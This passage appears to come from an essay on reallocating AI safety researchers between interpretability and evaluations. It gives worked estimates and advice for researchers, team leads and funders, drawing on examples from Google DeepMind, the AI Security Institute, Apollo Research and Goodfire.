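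Nanda also thinks people judge their own fit badly and apply to too few things, so the researcher should apply in several fields and use the results as evidence of her fit. If the gain from moving is positive under both her cautious and her hopeful estimates, she can move. If only one is positive, she should find the input that makes the difference and spend another week investigating it. If that doesn't settle the question, a secondment or a fixed-term contract with a right to return would do less harm than wrongly moving or wrongly staying.

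### What people who moved have reported

Geoffrey Irving's account shows that even an experienced researcher can badly misjudge transferability. When he agreed in December 2023 to leave Google DeepMind for the AI Security Institute, he expected to set aside technical research and advise policymakers instead. He thought most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside companies, which have the best access to advanced models. In *Reflections on AISI*, written shortly before he left the Institute, he calls this "a bad take". He now thinks only some of the research has to be done at companies, such as work that requires full access to the most capable models, and that company safety teams stick to a fairly narrow set of strategies.

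Irving's advisory work changed as well. At first about 80% of it was on safety cases and 20% on everything else. By the end, 20% was on alignment and 80% was with most of the Institute's other research teams. Within days of arriving he was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made in 2024. If he had put his 2023 expectations into the formula, he would have set q too low, and perhaps vB too. But Irving was unusually senior, and he encourages readers in the essay to apply to the Institute, so it is weaker evidence about what a researcher two years into her career would find.

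Bloom's move is closer to the probe researcher's. According to MATS's short profile *Joseph Bloom*, he maintained TransformerLens, a software package for studying models' internals, and wrote SAE Lens, a similar package for sparse autoencoders. He now heads the Institute's Model Transparency team, which works on how well people can monitor and audit AI systems and prevent scheming. He kept his tools and much of his subject, so q was presumably high.

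Bloom also argues that the job is valuable whether or not governments decide to act. If they do, they will need people who know what good rules look like. If they don't, tests that expose weak safeguards can still push companies towards slightly better ones. He was recruiting when he wrote this, and he labelled it a quick personal view. But the argument is useful because it prompts a candidate to ask whether the job would still matter if the government lost interest.

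Cody Rushing, whom Nanda mentored, went to work full-time on AI control at Redwood Research. Nanda thought this was great, and says he sometimes advises people who aren't specialised in interpretability to do something else. His support is reassuring because he might be expected to want more people in his own field. In all three cases, the man who moved or someone else speaks well of the move. Researchers who regretted moving have little reason to publish an essay saying so, so the record almost certainly makes moving look better than it is.

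### The team lead

A team lead usually loses less by giving a researcher a new project than by moving her to another group. Suppose a lead reassigns a researcher from improving sparse autoencoders to using them to find out what a new safety technique taught a model. She loses perhaps a tenth of a year in the switch, is 90% as useful afterwards, and doesn't need to be replaced. Over three years, the switch is worthwhile if the new project is more than 1.15 times as valuable as the old one. If the lead instead sends her to an evaluation group, with the same assumptions as in the evaluations example except that her post cannot be refilled, the new work has to be 2.1 times as valuable.

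Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the easier option of changing its projects while keeping the group together. In its essay explaining the change, the team describes the new work as broader than interpretability and says the name doesn't matter. In a talk about the same change, Nanda said the team keeps only projects that matter for advanced AI going well, suit interpretability researchers, and allow experiments on today's models. The team believes the new approach has already proved more promising, but it was judging its own decision and published no comparison of its output before and after.

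A lead can apply this project by project, asking who would act on the result and whether the team is better placed than others to get it. When the time set for exploration runs out, Google DeepMind's team reviews the project, ideally with someone who isn't working on it, and recommends at most one extension if nothing useful has turned up. People who go through several rounds without a result should switch to a project with a clear target. Some of the work suggested in Google DeepMind's companion essay serves other safety teams. For example, comparing a model before and after training can show what a safety technique changed. This gives evaluators some of the benefit of hiring an interpretability researcher without anyone changing jobs.

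The lead should consider moving people only after this, and should keep a core of people who can preserve the expertise. Evaluators, monitoring teams and regulators all draw on people who can read activations, and a group that loses all of them can't train more. If each member has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of losing the whole core within two years is 36% for one person, 13% for two and about 5% for three. These figures assume that people leave independently. If a competitor hires a whole team or a project loses its grant, all three may leave together, so the lead should also have the team document its tools and methods.

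The core shouldn't consist only of people who agree with Nanda. He wants some researchers to continue ambitious reverse-engineering in case he is wrong, and he hopes to find within a year or two that some of his current beliefs are false.

Plans for a team can change quickly, as they did at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Its *18-month update* (2024) describes an interpretability team developing a new way to break a model's parameters into simple mechanisms, and says the organisation wanted a large funder to help the team grow. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists no interpretability team. Apollo's first priority is now the science of scheming, or whether and how scheming will arise in future models. Evaluations come second because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo has also added a team that monitors coding agents and kept the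 governance team it had in 2024.

Apollo hasn't published its reasons in enough detail to tell whether this was a good use of its people. The case illustrates two risks for a lead. If a team needs a funder and none comes forward, it may lose even its core members. And a lead who moved their team into evaluations in 2024 because Apollo was an evaluation organisation would have seen evaluations become its second priority 18 months later.

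When hiring, a lead should also consider what each candidate would do if not hired. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* argues that an employer should be less inclined to hire a candidate who would do something nearly as valuable elsewhere. Few employers will turn down their best applicant for this reason, but a lead choosing between two similar candidates can prefer the one who would otherwise leave the field.

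### The funder

A funder should usually pay for mentors and jobs before funding more entrants, who already outnumber the available places. With $4 million, it could fund 40 fellowships at $100,000 each, but those fellows would mostly compete with existing ones for the same jobs. It could instead create four jobs for two years, for a senior researcher and three juniors, at $500,000 per person per year. The juniors could be fellows already trained elsewhere.

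The senior researcher may leave another safety group that needs her, so the grant does more good if she comes from a university or from ordinary AI research. A funder can also free up the time of existing senior staff. In December 2024 Apollo had about nine months of funding on average, and its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising instead of research and management. They wanted recurring commitments of at least $1 million. If two leaders each spend a quarter of their time raising money, a three-year grant frees the equivalent of half a senior person's time without a new hire. Apollo had an interest in making this case, but a funder can check it by asking applicants how their leaders spent the past month.

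Some of the most useful grants may be small. MATS Research's interviewees wanted mentors to give every fellow a structured assessment of their research judgement, speed, communication and independence, which would make hiring less risky. They also wanted trainees to practise on shared computing clusters and large codebases, since people who have only written code for themselves take longer to become useful. Both changes would reduce the supervision new hires need.

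A grant can also displace other funding. Suppose a grant to one group would produce three units of useful work, but there is an 80% chance that someone else would fund the group without it. The expected gain is 0.6 units. A grant to another group would produce half as much, but the chance that someone else would fund it is 20%, so the expected gain is 1.2 units. The difference shrinks if the other donor would spend the money it saves on something equally good, so the comparison matters most when the alternative funder is an investor with no interest in safety.

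Interpretability has such investors. In April 2025 Goodfire announced that it had raised $50 million for interpretability research, and it later announced partnerships in genomic medicine and materials science. A philanthropist who pays for similar work probably adds little, because a customer may want to buy the result. Investors' money can also produce tools that anyone can use, such as the sparse autoencoders Goodfire has released for two of Meta's Llama models.

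It is harder to find someone to pay for evidence that a popular method doesn't work. In 2024 Apollo argued that most interpretability research was closely tied to the directions AI companies were pursuing, and that an organisation outside those companies should improve and attack interpretability methods. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it wanted to be that organisation. Still, a funder that wants to support interpretability at all should look for this sort of work. Irving's criticism that company safety teams share a narrow range of strategies supports the same choice, though he also stood to gain from it because he was about to start an independent research organisation.

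Funders should be careful with employers' claims about what they lack. When Apollo Research advertised for people to work on monitoring, it said its main need was "more hands on deck". If a group needs people more than cash, another grant may go unspent. The funder might help more by paying for a recruiter, or by telling strong candidates it has turned down elsewhere about the jobs.

### How the decision goes wrong

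**Relabelled work can be mistaken for a move.** An interpretability team might rename its feature dictionaries "auditing tools", and the organisation might then report that its evaluation staff has doubled. Because renaming takes no effort, it can make a reallocation look quick and easy. The signs of relabelling are that the team still publishes the same kind of paper for the same readers, and nobody has tested more models or found a problem sooner. A lead or funder can check by comparing what the team produced, and who used it, in the six months before and after the change. A team can also change its work a good deal while keeping its name, as Google DeepMind's team did.

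Nanda said he argues against ambitious interpretability because too large a fraction of the field works on it, "not because I think it should be zero". Advice like this is right only until enough people follow it. With McAleese's headcounts and equal weights for the two fields, only 11 people need to move from interpretability to evaluations. If 30 move, the fields' combined output is lower than if nobody had moved, and the next person would add over 40% more in interpretability than in evaluations.

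Nobody coordinates these choices, and headcounts appear a year late, so when too many people have moved from interpretability to evaluations, the first signs will be in hiring. Evaluation groups will have several equally good finalists for each post, while interpretability posts will stay open longer. Anyone giving advice on which field to choose should date it and state roughly how many people it is meant for. Before following it, people should ask hiring groups how many good finalists they get now, because last year's shortage may have ended.

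Moving a senior researcher into a role where she supervises nobody can lose more than it gains. Suppose a senior interpretability researcher does work worth 1 a year herself and supervises three juniors, each of whom produces 0.5 more because of her. Her present job is worth 2.5. If others can replace at most 10% of that, her leaving loses at least 2.25, far more than the 0.93 that the new work gains in the evaluations example. The new employer sees a strong hire but not the loss, which appears later and elsewhere, when her juniors' projects stall or they leave the field.

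She can avoid most of this by asking how many people she would supervise, and by finding her juniors another supervisor before she leaves. Bloom runs a team and recruits for it, so his move probably added supervisors to the Institute. If she becomes an official and gets a rule changed for every company, that may be worth the loss even if she works alone, but she should have a particular rule in mind.

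An evaluation group can be busy, well staffed and widely cited without changing which models developers release or when. The warning signs are that its reports come out after the release, nobody has agreed in advance which results would lead them to act, and its staff can't name the person who reads their work. Irving says officials used technical research in important decisions, much of it out of public view. That may well be true, but an outsider can't count how often it happened.

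Designing the test around a decision is the best protection. In October 2026 Apollo proposed that evaluators embedded in AI companies should check specific claims in a developer's safety case, so that each test could show a claim to be false. An evaluator can also record which decision each test was for, when that decision was due, and whether the result changed anything. If no result has changed anything after a year, the vB she used when she moved was too high, and she should redo the calculation with a lower one.
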